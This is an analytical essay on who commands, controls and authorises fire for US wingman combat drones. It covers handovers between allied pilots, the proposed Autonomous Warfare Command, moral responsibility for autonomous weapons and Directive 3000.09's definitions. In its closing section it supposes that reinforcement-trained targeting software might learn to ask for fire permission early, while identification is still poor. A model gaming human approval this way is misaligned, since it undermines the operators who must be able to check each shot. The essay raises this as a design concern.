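A joint force commander runs an American campaign and puts an air component commander, usually a general, in charge of the air part. The air component commander normally has operational control of Air Force units, which covers organising them and assigning their missions, and tactical control of aircraft that other services make available, which covers only directing their movements within a mission. The same commander often runs the region's air defences.

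The general works through an air operations centre. Planners there write the air tasking order, a daily schedule of missions, aircraft and weapons. For a wingman drone, the order could specify the payload and which fighters the drone will meet. Another team at the centre follows the day's flying and revises the order as the situation changes.

Battle managers connect the centre to the aircraft. They warn crews of threats and send fighters towards targets, working at ground radar sites called control and reporting centres or aboard radar planes. Air University, the US Air Force's education centre, compares a battle manager to an "offensive coordinator", the American football coach who plans the attacking plays.

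In the air, a flight lead directs a small group of aircraft, and a mission commander leads a large mission with several types. The mission commander acts on behalf of the air component commander and, despite the title, has no command responsibility for the units taking part. A fighter pilot who orders a drone to search a valley therefore acts on the air component commander's authority and is not the drone's commander. The general who holds that authority may be a thousand kilometres away and unaware of the order.

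The drone also belongs to a unit. At a panel recorded in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Jensen of the Experimental Operations Unit said the service had labelled these units "autonomous fighter squadrons" and was still working out what kinds of people they need. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who ran the purchase of the drones, added that they will not have to share bases with crewed fighters. The people who maintain a drone and know how it behaves may therefore never meet the pilots who direct it in combat.

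### Cockpit or command centre

Air forces disagree about how far down this chain decisions should go. In the Mitchell Institute paper *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, Major Greg Galey (2026) argues for delegation. He borrows an idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who called a system "tightly coupled" if its parts depend on each other so closely that a small fault spreads. Galey wants information to be tightly coupled, so that everyone sees the same picture, and decisions to be loosely coupled, so that units can keep fighting if they lose their link to headquarters.

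Galey's best example is the Battle of Britain. Radar stations and ground observers fed reports into a network that gave all of Fighter Command a common picture of each raid. Local sector stations then launched and directed the fighters without waiting for London. He finds a similar pattern in the Normandy landings and the 1991 Gulf War. But he picked his cases to illustrate the argument, so they cannot show how often delegation went wrong.

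He argues that delegation works because subordinates understand the commander's purpose and can judge what the commander would want. That is a good reason to trust a flight lead, but it does not apply to a drone's mission software, which has only the limits and goals that people gave it.

*Cockpit or Command Center?*, a 2024 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that whether a pilot or a command centre should direct CCAs depends on the mission. In a fight against enemy aircraft, the situation changes too quickly for a distant headquarters, so the pilot should direct the drones. Attacks on supply lines need careful coordination with missiles and ships, which favours a command centre. When aircraft support troops, a controller on the ground might take over the drones and, in effect, do the pilot's job.

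One of the paper's examples shows the tradeoff in choosing who commands the drones. A squadron of F-35s is hunting enemy fighters with its CCAs when headquarters learns that other enemy jets are about to attack a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. If headquarters can direct the drones separately, it can send them to help, but the F-35 pilots then continue their mission at greater risk than they had planned for. A pilot whose plan relied on four extra missiles could lose them halfway through, on a lawful order from someone who has a wider view of the war but knows less about that fight.

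The scenarios assume that both sides can still use space and cyber systems to support their aircraft. This assumption favours the command centre, which might not be able to reach the drones at all under heavy jamming.

### Who may order a shot

Engagement authority is the right, given by the chain of command, to order a weapon fired at a target. It is separate from control, so a pilot who fully controls an armed drone may still need permission to fire.

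For air defence, the authority starts with the area air defence commander, who often also runs the air campaign. The commander can delegate it to regional or sector commanders, including a control and reporting centre. According to the U.S. Air Force, the centre may be the lowest level with this authority when friendly and hostile aircraft are hard to tell apart. A pilot would then have to call the centre and wait for an answer. When identification is easier, the commander can let flight leads decide.

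A useful delegation specifies who may fire, at what, where, until when and on what evidence. For example, an order might allow flight leads north of a certain line to engage any aircraft that two independent sources have identified as hostile. It might take effect only if contact with the operations centre fails, and expire at 06:00. The Air Force calls such permissions conditions-based authorities. It warns that subordinates with too little authority may exceed it because they have to act, while too much may make their operations chaotic and uncoordinated.

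All of this delegation is between people, since the doctrine lets a general give authority to subordinate commanders, not to drones. A pilot who loads a drone with an area and a type of target is using engagement authority, not passing it to the drone. This rules out the excuse that "the drone was authorised to fire". A person gave the order, and investigators can ask whether that person had the right to give it.

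Rules of engagement usually let a pilot fire back at an attacker without asking permission. The case for letting a drone fire to save itself is much weaker, because nobody is aboard and its owner accepted some risk of losing it. The case is stronger if the drone is protecting the crewed fighter behind it. An air force should decide before the flight when a drone may fire in defence, because there will be no time to request permission during an attack.

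### One drone, many controllers

A traditional fighter has the same pilot from takeoff to landing. Under the roles-based scheme in a Headquarters U.S. Air Force briefing, control of a CCA will instead pass between air traffic controllers and several tactical controllers, while control centres keep track of the aircraft. Jensen told the AFA panel that "potentially dozens of different people" might interact with one drone in a day. General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force's Warfare Center, expects control of drones to pass back and forth between the crewed aircraft directing them, which the Air Force calls "quarterbacks".

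Reaper crews near an airfield have long launched the aircraft and then handed control to another crew, often in the United States, for the mission. Both crews have no other tasks during the handover and can talk through a checklist, whereas two fighter pilots might have to hand over a drone while avoiding missiles.

Under this scheme, if one fighter runs low on fuel or is shot down, another can use its drones, and no unit has to keep a dedicated pilot for each one. But no single person sees a drone's whole flight. A controller who took over ten minutes ago may not know that the drone's radar has twice misidentified a ridge as a vehicle in the past three hours, unless somebody passes that on.

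None of these roles carries engagement authority by itself. An air traffic controller can turn an armed drone away from an airliner but should not order it to fire. The software should accept an order to fire only from someone who holds engagement authority, whoever is steering the drone. Otherwise, anyone with a radio connection to the drone could order it to kill without authorization from the chain of command.

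### A handover between allies

An American F-22 pilot who is low on fuel could plausibly hand control of an armed FQ-44 to a Dutch F-35 pilot, though probably not for some years. The Netherlands is acquiring prototype CCAs, and the US Air Force is considering the F-35 as a controller.

NATO governments keep full command of their own forces and delegate narrower powers to allied commanders, so a Dutch pilot can direct an American drone only if both governments have agreed to it before takeoff. The tasking order should also name the pilot's flight as a possible controller. In many coalition operations, each country has an officer in the operations centre who can veto missions for its aircraft. The two governments would have to decide in advance which country's officer can veto a mission for an American drone directed by a Dutch pilot.

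In the air, the F-22 pilot tells the Dutch pilot the drone's fuel, weapons and task, and which contacts it is following. The F-22 then transfers control to the Dutch fighter by data link. The transfer ends when the drone confirms it, and a battle manager should record the time. The Dutch pilot then gives the drone a new task or confirms the old one.

Several things have to pass between the pilots, and the confirmation message covers only one of them.

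| What the Dutch pilot needs | How it arrives | How it can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | The drone's confirmation message | Both pilots, or neither, believe they have it |
| Engagement authority | An order from the chain of command | The pilot assumes it came with control |
| Knowledge of the contacts | A spoken briefing or data link | "Probably hostile" becomes "hostile" in the retelling |
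| The drone's current limits | The cockpit display | An order from the first pilot is still active |

An order given before a handover could do the most damage. If the American pilot approved a shot and control changed while the drone was still moving into range, the drone might fire on the approval of someone who no longer controls it. The safest rule is that every approval expires at handover and the new controller must approve the shot again. This would sometimes mean missing a good shot, but it would ensure that the person in control has decided to take it.

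The two countries' rules of engagement may also differ. Suppose the Dutch rules require a pilot to see the target before firing and the American rules do not. In practice the stricter rule on each point would probably have to apply, because a pilot cannot set aside national orders when firing another country's missile, and the United States is unlikely to let an ally use its weapons under looser rules than its own. Planners could load the stricter rules into the drone beforehand. The Netherlands is also a party to the First Additional Protocol and the United States is not, though both accept many of the same duties as customary law.

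If, during the handover, the operations centre diverts the drone to protect a tanker, the American pilot, the Dutch pilot and the centre may each have a reasonable claim to direct it. A fixed order of priority would settle this, provided the drone's software and everyone involved use the same one.

Simpson, in *Live Airborne Exchange of UAS Control*, reports a demonstration by the British defence company QinetiQ in which two helicopter crews, after a short training programme, exchanged control of drones in flight using ordinary tablets and radios. The test shows that the exchange itself need not be difficult. It did not raise questions about national rules or engagement authority, because it was a company demonstration with no plan to fire weapons.

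### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In 2026 American politicians and officials proposed a new headquarters for drones. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would create one as a combatant command under a four-star general. A combatant command runs operations for a region or a particular kind of warfare, and its head answers to the defence secretary and the president.

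Around the start of July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems who would report directly to the top of the department (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Its purpose is largely to fix a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with the technology, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component of the command.

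*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set the timetable for the new command. Project Agincourt, the team building the command, had until 4 December to send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics. It has until 31 December to confer with Congress about the command's powers and until 7 January 2027 to send President Trump a nominee for commander. The command should reach a first working capability by 1 October 2027.

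A new combatant command needs legislation, although according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up money depends on a budget bill that may not pass. It also describes problems with force structure, meaning which units and people the command would have.

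Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which could include buying equipment, as Special Operations Command already does. Those authorities might suit small drones that several services neglect, but they may suit wingman drones less well because a CCA is useful only with a fighter. A headquarters that managed the drones apart from the fighters could make it harder for drone and fighter crews to train together. A single headquarters could, however, set common rules for handovers between services, which no service can do alone.

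The memo describes the command's mission as mainly building and sustaining unmanned forces, so the command is unlikely to change who orders a particular drone to fire in a war over the Pacific. It could change who answers for the drone's software and training when something goes wrong.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. He imagined an aircraft run by advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender.

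1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. We owe this even to our enemies.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, for reasons that arise from its own experience and processing.
3. Its designers are not fairly to blame. They may have warned the buyer that it could make mistakes, and they could not predict choices it learned to make later.
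4. The officer who sent it is not fairly to blame either, because the officer's orders did not determine which target it chose.
5. The machine cannot take the blame, because nothing we could do to it would count as punishment.
6. Nobody else is left, so using such a weapon is wrong.

Most of the dispute concerns the fourth step. An artillery officer cannot control exactly where each shell will land, yet answers for firing into a crowded town. Critics say that an officer who releases an unpredictable machine likewise answers for the risk. Sparrow accepted this reply for weapons that merely miss, but thought that holding the officer responsible became unfair as machines came closer to making real choices. Critics can answer that the officer is responsible for a different act, sending the machine. This seems right to me when the officer had good reason to expect trouble.

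The second step limits where the argument applies today. Sparrow was writing about machines with much more independence than a drone that fires when an operator approves a particular target. The argument comes closer to applying if a pilot approves only an area and a type of aircraft and lets software select the target.

### The reply from command responsibility

Military law already makes commanders answer for acts they did not order. After the Second World War, an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control troops who committed atrocities in the Philippines, although how much he knew was disputed. Under the modern doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable if they had effective control over subordinates, knew or should have known of the subordinates' crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or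 punish them.

By analogy, a commander who sent out a drone after reading test reports showing that it confused two types of aircraft could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software. The duty to punish subordinates would become a duty to ground the drones and correct the fault.

The analogy is imperfect because the doctrine requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. A drone has no intentions and cannot commit one, so a prosecutor would probably do better to charge the commander directly with a reckless or unlawful attack. The doctrine also doesn't hold a commander liable for a crime that no reasonable commander could have prevented. A human subordinate who commits such a crime still stands trial, but when a drone causes the same harm, nobody stands trial in the subordinate's place. Sparrow's gap remains only in these cases, so it is much smaller than the one he described.

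### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She worried that when the system fails, people blame the nearest operator, who had little control over it, and the system keeps its reputation.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room led operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Much of the early blame went to the operators. A fighter display that shows "order sent" where a pilot expects "order carried out" could mislead the pilot in the same way.

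Sparrow asks who deserves blame and Elish describes who tends to get it, so both can be right about the same accident. If nobody clearly deserves the blame, an institution under pressure may be even more tempted to blame the pilot whose name appears in the control log. Elish's cases show that this happens, but they cover too few accidents to establish how often.

### Weapon, subordinate or trained animal

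How people divide the blame for a drone's actions depends partly on how they think of the drone. They can treat it as a weapon, which fits current law best, or as a subordinate, which fits the way pilots give it orders. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes a third model, in which the drone is like a military dog and the person directing it is its handler.

| Model | Who answers for a wrongful attack | Where the model fits badly |
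| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapon | Whoever ordered it to fire, or whoever supplied or approved a faulty one | Few weapons search and change course for an hour |
| Subordinate | The superior who failed to prevent it | A drone cannot recognise an unlawful order or stand trial |
| Trained animal | The handler who let it off the leash | A dog rarely changes handlers in the middle of an attack |

Wood mainly argues that trust depends more on familiarity with a system than on knowing how it works inside. A dog handler cannot explain how the dog's brain works but can sense when the dog is about to misbehave. Handlers of AI systems should therefore help train them, try to trick them into failing, and help find the fault when a mission goes wrong. In the field, handlers must halt a strike if the risk to civilians is too great. The handler is responsible for what the system does because the job includes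 judging when it is safe to release.

One weakness of the model, which Wood partly concedes, is that dog owners do not always predict their pets' behaviour well. Familiarity can make people confident without making them accurate. Wood also notes that a software fault can spread across a whole fleet, unlike one dog's fright. The paper is a philosophical argument, and only experiments with real crews could show whether handlers' instincts are reliable.

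The Air Force's plans would make such familiarity hard to build. Jensen told the AFA panel that he would like to report a fault after a flight and have corrected software the next morning. This is an excellent way to fix faults, but the pilot may be directing a slightly different "dog" each day. With dozens of people sharing a drone, few will know it well. Wood suggests pairing a handler with a particular program and loading that program into whichever aircraft is available. That could work for the staff of an autonomous fighter squadron, but it would be much harder for a Dutch pilot who takes over the drone in mid-air.

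### A friendly aircraft is hit

In the handover described earlier between the F-22 and the F-35, the drone's missile hits an allied fighter three minutes after the Dutch pilot takes control. The fighter's identification transponder had failed. By the time of the hit, the drone, flying at 900 kilometres an hour, has covered 45 kilometres under its new controller. Who should answer for the hit depends on how the shot came about.

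In one version, the American pilot approved the shot before the handover and the approval stayed active. Under the weapon model, the American pilot ordered the attack and has to explain how the target was identified. Whoever designed a handover that kept old approvals active also bears much of the responsibility. The handler model gives a weaker case for holding the Dutch pilot responsible, because that pilot was in control of the drone but may not have known that the attack was already under way. The control log also shows the Dutch pilot in control, so Elish's warning matters most here.

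In another case, the Dutch pilot approved the shot because the drone had labelled the aircraft hostile. Under the weapon model, responsibility now falls on the Dutch pilot, and an investigator would ask what that pilot could have checked in the time available. Under Wood's model, the investigator would also ask who decided that a pilot with three minutes' experience of this drone was fit to release its weapons. If the pilot had never trained with that software, most of the fault may lie with the officers who allowed the handover.

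Responsibility is hardest to assign when the software, rather than either pilot, chose the target. In this version, the American pilot told the drone to attack any hostile fighter in a certain area, and the Dutch pilot confirmed the task. Both pilots answer for the limits they set or accepted, including whether they checked for friendly flights, and the general answers for allowing such orders. If all three took reasonable care and the software failed in a way that no test had revealed, no one can fairly be held responsible, which is the gap Sparrow describes. Many people would call the result an accident, like a crash caused by a hidden crack in a wing, but Sparrow could reply that the software, unlike the wing, selected someone to kill.

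The subordinate model helps least in all three versions. A mistaken attack on one's own side is not normally a war crime, so command responsibility in its strict form would not apply. Investigators would instead look for negligence or disobedience under national military law. Each country would normally deal with its own pilot, while the software company might face only a contract dispute. Three separate inquiries could each find that the people under review followed their instructions, without anyone examining the handover as a whole. The two governments could prevent this by agreeing in advance on a joint investigation and a shared record of who had control, who held engagement authority and which software version was flying the drone.

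## Where semi-autonomous weapons end and autonomous weapons begin

Responsibility for the friendly-fire case was hardest to assign when software had chosen the target, and US policy also uses target selection to separate semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons. A weapon is semi-autonomous if a person has selected what it attacks, and autonomous if its software can make that selection. Autonomous weapons usually need approval from senior officials. In air combat, it is hard to decide what counts as selecting an aircraft that is 100 kilometres away and visible only to a drone.

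### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have tried to measure autonomy with numbered levels since the 1970s. The best-known scale comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied undersea robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), they described ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. Put simply, the levels are:

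1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts, then tells the person.
8. It acts and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts and tells the person only if its program calls for that.
10. It decides and acts without any regard to the person.

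The difference between levels 5 and 6 is large for a weapon, because a level 6 drone will fire if the pilot is distracted and does nothing, whereas a level 5 drone will hold its fire.

A single autonomy level cannot describe a drone that navigates by itself but needs a pilot's approval to fire. For example, a wingman drone might plan its own route and report it only when asked (level 8), choose where to point its radar and then report what it did (level 7), recommend one target (level 4), and fire only if the pilot approves (level 5). These levels average 6, but a level 6 drone would be more dangerous because it would fire unless the pilot objected in time.

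In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed part of this problem by dividing a task into four functions and giving each its own level of automation.

| Function | What a wingman drone might do |
| --- | --- |
| Gathering information | Point its radar and infrared camera |
| Analysis | Work out that a contact is probably a fighter and where it will be in a minute |
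| Decision | Choose whether to attack the contact, and with which missile |
| Action | Fly into range and release the missile |

They thought designers could automate the first two functions heavily if the machinery was reliable, but urged more restraint with decisions where a mistake could have serious consequences. This is much better than a single number, but it leaves out two things. A drone makes many decisions, and it matters far more who decides whom to attack than who decides when to turn back for fuel. The functions also affect each other. If the software labels a contact "hostile" and the rules of engagement allow attacks on hostile aircraft, the analysis has already largely determined the decision.

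In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts, advised the Pentagon to stop trying to define levels of autonomy. The Pentagon's weapons policy, issued the same year, has no such levels. It distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons mainly by whether a human or the weapon selects the target.

### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

That policy is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Pentagon replaced it with a longer version in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by annual reviews. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version since. It could have issued one without publicity, but the 2023 text is the latest public version.

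The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, provided they don't need the operator's input to attack.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A "specific target group" is a discrete set of potential targets, such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a type of target, such as a model of aircraft. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, considers this the most significant clarification in the new text because the phrase had caused considerable confusion (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023).

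The main requirement in the definition is that an operator, such as the pilot, selects the targets. A drone could therefore perform most of the kill chain alone and remain semi-autonomous. Its software may find, track and identify potential targets and bring them to the pilot's attention. Once the pilot has selected some, the software may also rank them, decide when to fire and guide the missile to its target.

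The directive is much less clear about what a person must do or know in order to select a target. It defines target selection as the "identification" of a target for engagement, yet it also lists "identifying potential targets" among the things software may do. The two passages are consistent only if selecting means picking an aircraft out for attack rather than working out what it is. On that reading, a pilot who taps a symbol on a screen has selected the target, even if the drone's software alone decided that the symbol represented an enemy fighter. Whether the pilot really made a choice depends on how far the pilot could check the software's identification, and people tend to accept a machine's answer too easily.

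The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they *can* do and semi-autonomous weapons by what people *intend* them to do. A drone seems to fit both definitions if its software can pick its own targets but its owner intends to use it only against targets a pilot has picked. In practice the owner's intention would probably decide the category, because the directive's exemptions also depend on intended use. That intention is much harder for outsiders to verify than a capability, which they can test.

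Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the 2023 text drops the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person. A target that a battle-management program assigns to a drone has therefore not been selected "by an operator", even if the program runs at a senior headquarters.

The directive requires that weapon designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without saying which levels are appropriate. It does not ban autonomous weapons, and the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision. People often describe the directive as stricter than it is. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger of Air Combat Command, for example, told a 2026 panel that it requires humans to remain in control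 of lethal decisions, Aerospace America reported. Borger added that operators confirm that a target is hostile and authorise the weapon's release. That may well be how the Air Force plans to use CCAs, but the directive does not require it for every weapon.

### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer, must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve entry into service.

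The reviewers must verify that the weapon keeps its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. They also consider the risk to anything other than the target, testing under realistic conditions that include enemy countermeasures, and whether engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it doesn't work as intended. Military lawyers review it separately. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, a standard Scharre calls softer than the old requirement to "ensure" that it does.

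Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Exempt use | Main conditions | Example with a wingman drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous attack | The weapon has no mode in which its owner intends it to select targets | A pilot selects each aircraft the drone attacks |
| Defence of crewed vehicles or staffed bases | An operator supervises; the targets are equipment; the attack is urgent or comes in overwhelming numbers | The drone shoots down missiles flying at the fighter it accompanies |
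| Defence of uncrewed vehicles | An operator supervises; the targets are equipment | The drone shoots down an aircraft attacking another drone |
| Non-lethal, non-physical force | The targets are equipment | The drone chooses which radars to jam |

The two defensive exemptions could matter a great deal for wingman drones. The word "equipment" rules out attacks aimed at people, but Scharre lists aircraft among the permitted targets. The exemption therefore seems to cover a crewed fighter, although destroying one will often kill the pilot. Scharre also noticed that the exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles, unlike the other, is not limited to local defence against urgent or massed attacks. An air force could argue that a drone protecting other drones may select and attack an enemy fighter long before that fighter launches anything. Calling this defence would be a stretch, but the text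 does not rule it out.

Both exemptions require supervision, meaning that an operator can stop the attack before it does unacceptable damage. The operator cannot do this if jamming cuts the link. A drone that may defend its formation under a pilot's supervision would need senior approval to do so unsupervised.

Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the directive does not cover early research and field experiments, the stage CCAs were then in. They are now in production. The Air Force calls them "semi-autonomous systems", and if it is using the term as the directive defines it, they need no senior review. The Pentagon's purchasing rules should at least require the programme to document that it falls under an exemption.

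If the Air Force gave a semi-autonomous drone a mode for choosing its own targets, the drone would need senior review unless the mode fitted another exemption. Commanders in the field may not use or modify a weapon this way without approval from that review. They therefore may not load the same drones with looser instructions before takeoff on their own authority, which would be the most tempting shortcut in a war with heavy jamming.

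The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Scharre calls this an escape clause from the entire approval process and observes that any one of the reviewing officials can now request the waiver. Heavy losses caused by jamming would be an obvious reason to request one.

### Five orders to a drone

Suppose a fighter pilot has sent a drone armed with two missiles towards several enemy fighters, and it is now 100 kilometres ahead. The pilot might give it any of five orders, and only one clearly makes it an autonomous weapon.

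| What happens | Who selects the target | Category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pilot picks one aircraft | The pilot | Semi-autonomous |
| The pilot approves a named group of four | The pilot selects the group, and software picks among them | Semi-autonomous |
| The pilot authorises attacks on any aircraft that meets set criteria in a zone for ten minutes | Software | Autonomous |
| The pilot approves one aircraft, then the link fails | The pilot, before the failure | Semi-autonomous, if the drone attacks that same aircraft |
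| The pilot fires a missile whose seeker chooses among nearby aircraft | The pilot, if the seeker can find only approved aircraft | Depends on how the pilot uses the missile |

The easiest case is an order to attack one aircraft. If the pilot selects the aircraft at 14:02 and the drone fires at 14:06, once the target is in range, the drone is still semi-autonomous, because the software in a semi-autonomous weapon is allowed to decide when to fire. In those four minutes, a target flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 60 kilometres and may now be above a city. The duty to call off an unlawful attack continues after the pilot selects the target, so the pilot needs a way to cancel the attack.

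If the pilot selects a group of four aircraft, the drone may attack whichever of them it can reach first. It may not attack a fifth aircraft that joins them, even one of the same type on the same mission, because nobody selected it. If the group splits up and two of its members mix with another flight, the software has to keep track of which radar contacts the pilot approved. If it confuses them, the drone could attack an aircraft that no person considered.

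An order that gives the drone a zone and a set of criteria, such as "attack any fighter of this model in this square for ten minutes", describes a type of target, which the directive explicitly excludes from the meaning of a specific group. The drone would then be a supervised autonomous weapon rather than a semi-autonomous one, even if the pilot chose the criteria with care and can watch and cancel each attack.

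If the zone contains exactly four aircraft when the pilot gives the order, approving the zone amounts to approving those four only if the order is limited to them. An aircraft at 900 kilometres an hour flies 150 kilometres in ten minutes, so if the order lasts that long, any aircraft within 150 kilometres of the zone could enter it before the order expires. For a zone 50 kilometres square, the zone and this surrounding area together are about forty times the size of the zone alone. The pilot has approved a description, and the software will decide which aircraft fit it, including some that were far outside the zone when the pilot gave the order.

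Such an order is not necessarily unlawful or reckless. Tight criteria might put few civilians at risk over an ocean that airlines have stopped crossing. The order also sets limits on time and place, as the directive requires. Reviewers could approve a weapon for this use, but the Air Force should not describe it as semi-autonomous.

A drone that loses its link after the pilot has selected a target remains semi-autonomous if it completes that attack, but not if it looks for a different target. For uncrewed aircraft, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) explicitly required a design that, after losing communications, would attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected. The 2023 text has no such clause. The general definition leads to the same result, so the law has probably changed little, but engineers no longer have an explicit instruction.

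It is harder to tell whether the drone is still following the same aircraft. Suppose its radar loses the target for 30 seconds. At 900 kilometres an hour, the target could by then be anywhere within 7.5 kilometres of where the drone last detected it, an area of about 180 square kilometres. After a minute, the area is four times as large. If the radar then finds two aircraft in it, the software may pick the one the pilot did not approve, and without a link no one can correct it. It seems right to treat that choice as a new selection and to make the drone hold its fire. The directive supports this. It requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack as its operator intended to end the attack or get further input, and a drone without a link cannot get further input.

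**Target selection by the seeker.** Some missiles fly towards a predicted position and start looking for the target only when they are close. If a seeker switches on 15 kilometres away and searches 10 degrees to either side, it covers a circle about 5 kilometres across, which could easily contain several aircraft. The directive still counts such missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker will find only the selected targets. If all the aircraft in the circle belong to an approved group, the classification is the same whichever of them the seeker selects. It also stays the same if a friendly fighter strays into the circle, although the result may be a terrible accident.

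The same missile can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how it is used. A pilot can fire an AIM-120 without a radar lock, which American pilots call a "mad dog" launch, and the missile will go after the first aircraft its seeker finds. The pilot has still selected a target if one enemy is in plain view and nobody else is near, but has selected only a direction if the missile is fired into distant, mixed traffic. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that only doctrine and policy keep some weapons in the semi-autonomous category. Relying on doctrine and policy is reasonable for a missile that searches for a few seconds, but would be a weak safeguard for a drone that can search for an hour.

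### The live-fire announcement

The U.S. Air Force promised in its announcement of the July 2026 missile test that CCAs will not employ weapons autonomously. General White, however, said they can carry out the "weapon employment sequence" autonomously within parameters that the pilot sets.

The statements are consistent if "employ" has two meanings. In the promise, it means deciding to attack. In White's statement, it refers to the "sequence" of steps that follow the decision, such as flying into range, passing the target's position to the missile and releasing it. A pilot could select one aircraft and set parameters such as the maximum range and the latest time for the shot, and the drone could carry out those steps. This is the first of the five orders, and the directive allows software to time the shot.

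They would contradict each other if the parameters could describe the target, as they do in the order that sets a zone and criteria. Saying that the pilot "decided on the release" by setting its conditions is a weak defence, because someone sets the conditions for every autonomous weapon.

The test does not show which kind of parameters White meant, because it used a single digital target and the drone's software may have had nothing to choose between. Earlier tests in the series had checked how the drone handled with a missile attached and whether it carried out operators' commands precisely in simulation, but they did not test target selection.

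Older statements make the first reading more likely. In 2022 General Joseph Kunkel, then a planning director at Air Force headquarters, said a person would consent to each weapon leaving the aircraft, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’*. Kunkel imagined a pilot going through the possible targets and telling the drone "live, live, die", which is clearly selection. General Scott Jobe of Air Combat Command spoke of targeting "a particular track", meaning one contact that the sensors are following, but also of a human "on the loop for the foreseeable future". A person on the loop can usually only stop an attack, which is a weaker role than consenting to it. Jobe probably used the phrase loosely, since he spoke in the same briefing of a human "in or on the loop". He also thought that some jamming and other non-physical attacks might need a person's approval, which is stricter than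 the directive, since it exempts them.

The better reading is therefore that the pilot approves a particular target, but these statements are promises about policy, which can change without a new aircraft. The Air Force could remove most of the doubt by stating whether a pilot's approval can ever cover a target aircraft that nobody had detected when the pilot gave it.

No operator can control a drone after its link fails, so the announcement overstates the operator's control when it adds that the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". It would be more accurate to promise that the drone will not attack any new target until someone regains control of it.

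### Software that asks before it fires

The Eglin test team required software to get a person's permission just before each simulated shot. This rule is stricter than the directive, which would have allowed a pilot to select a target once and let the software choose when to fire. Major McMullen said the rule applied even to programs trained by deep reinforcement learning. The flights with the F-15E and F-16 included a two-against-two scenario beyond visual range.

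Requiring the pilot's approval before an attack is especially useful with learned software, because its decisions are harder to trace than those of a conventional program. The pilot can stop a bad attack without understanding why the software selected it. The requirement works best if a separate, simple piece of code keeps the weapon locked until the pilot approves, so that nothing the main program has learned can bypass the lock.

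The operator can clearly select a target only if the request identifies it, as in "Ready to fire at the northern aircraft of the pair, proceed?" With "Ready to fire, proceed?", the pilot is asked only to approve an action. Testers would also need to check how the software has learned to make requests. If training rewarded hits and punished delay, a program might learn to ask early, while the identification is still poor, to have permission in advance.

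Requiring a pilot to approve each shot slows a drone's attack. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 900 kilometres an hour each close the distance by half a kilometre every second, so they are 5 kilometres closer if the pilot takes ten seconds to answer. That delay is often acceptable beyond visual range, but at close range it could lose the fight. The requirement also burdens a pilot who receives requests from several drones at once, and an air force that found it too slow would be tempted to let one approval cover several shots.

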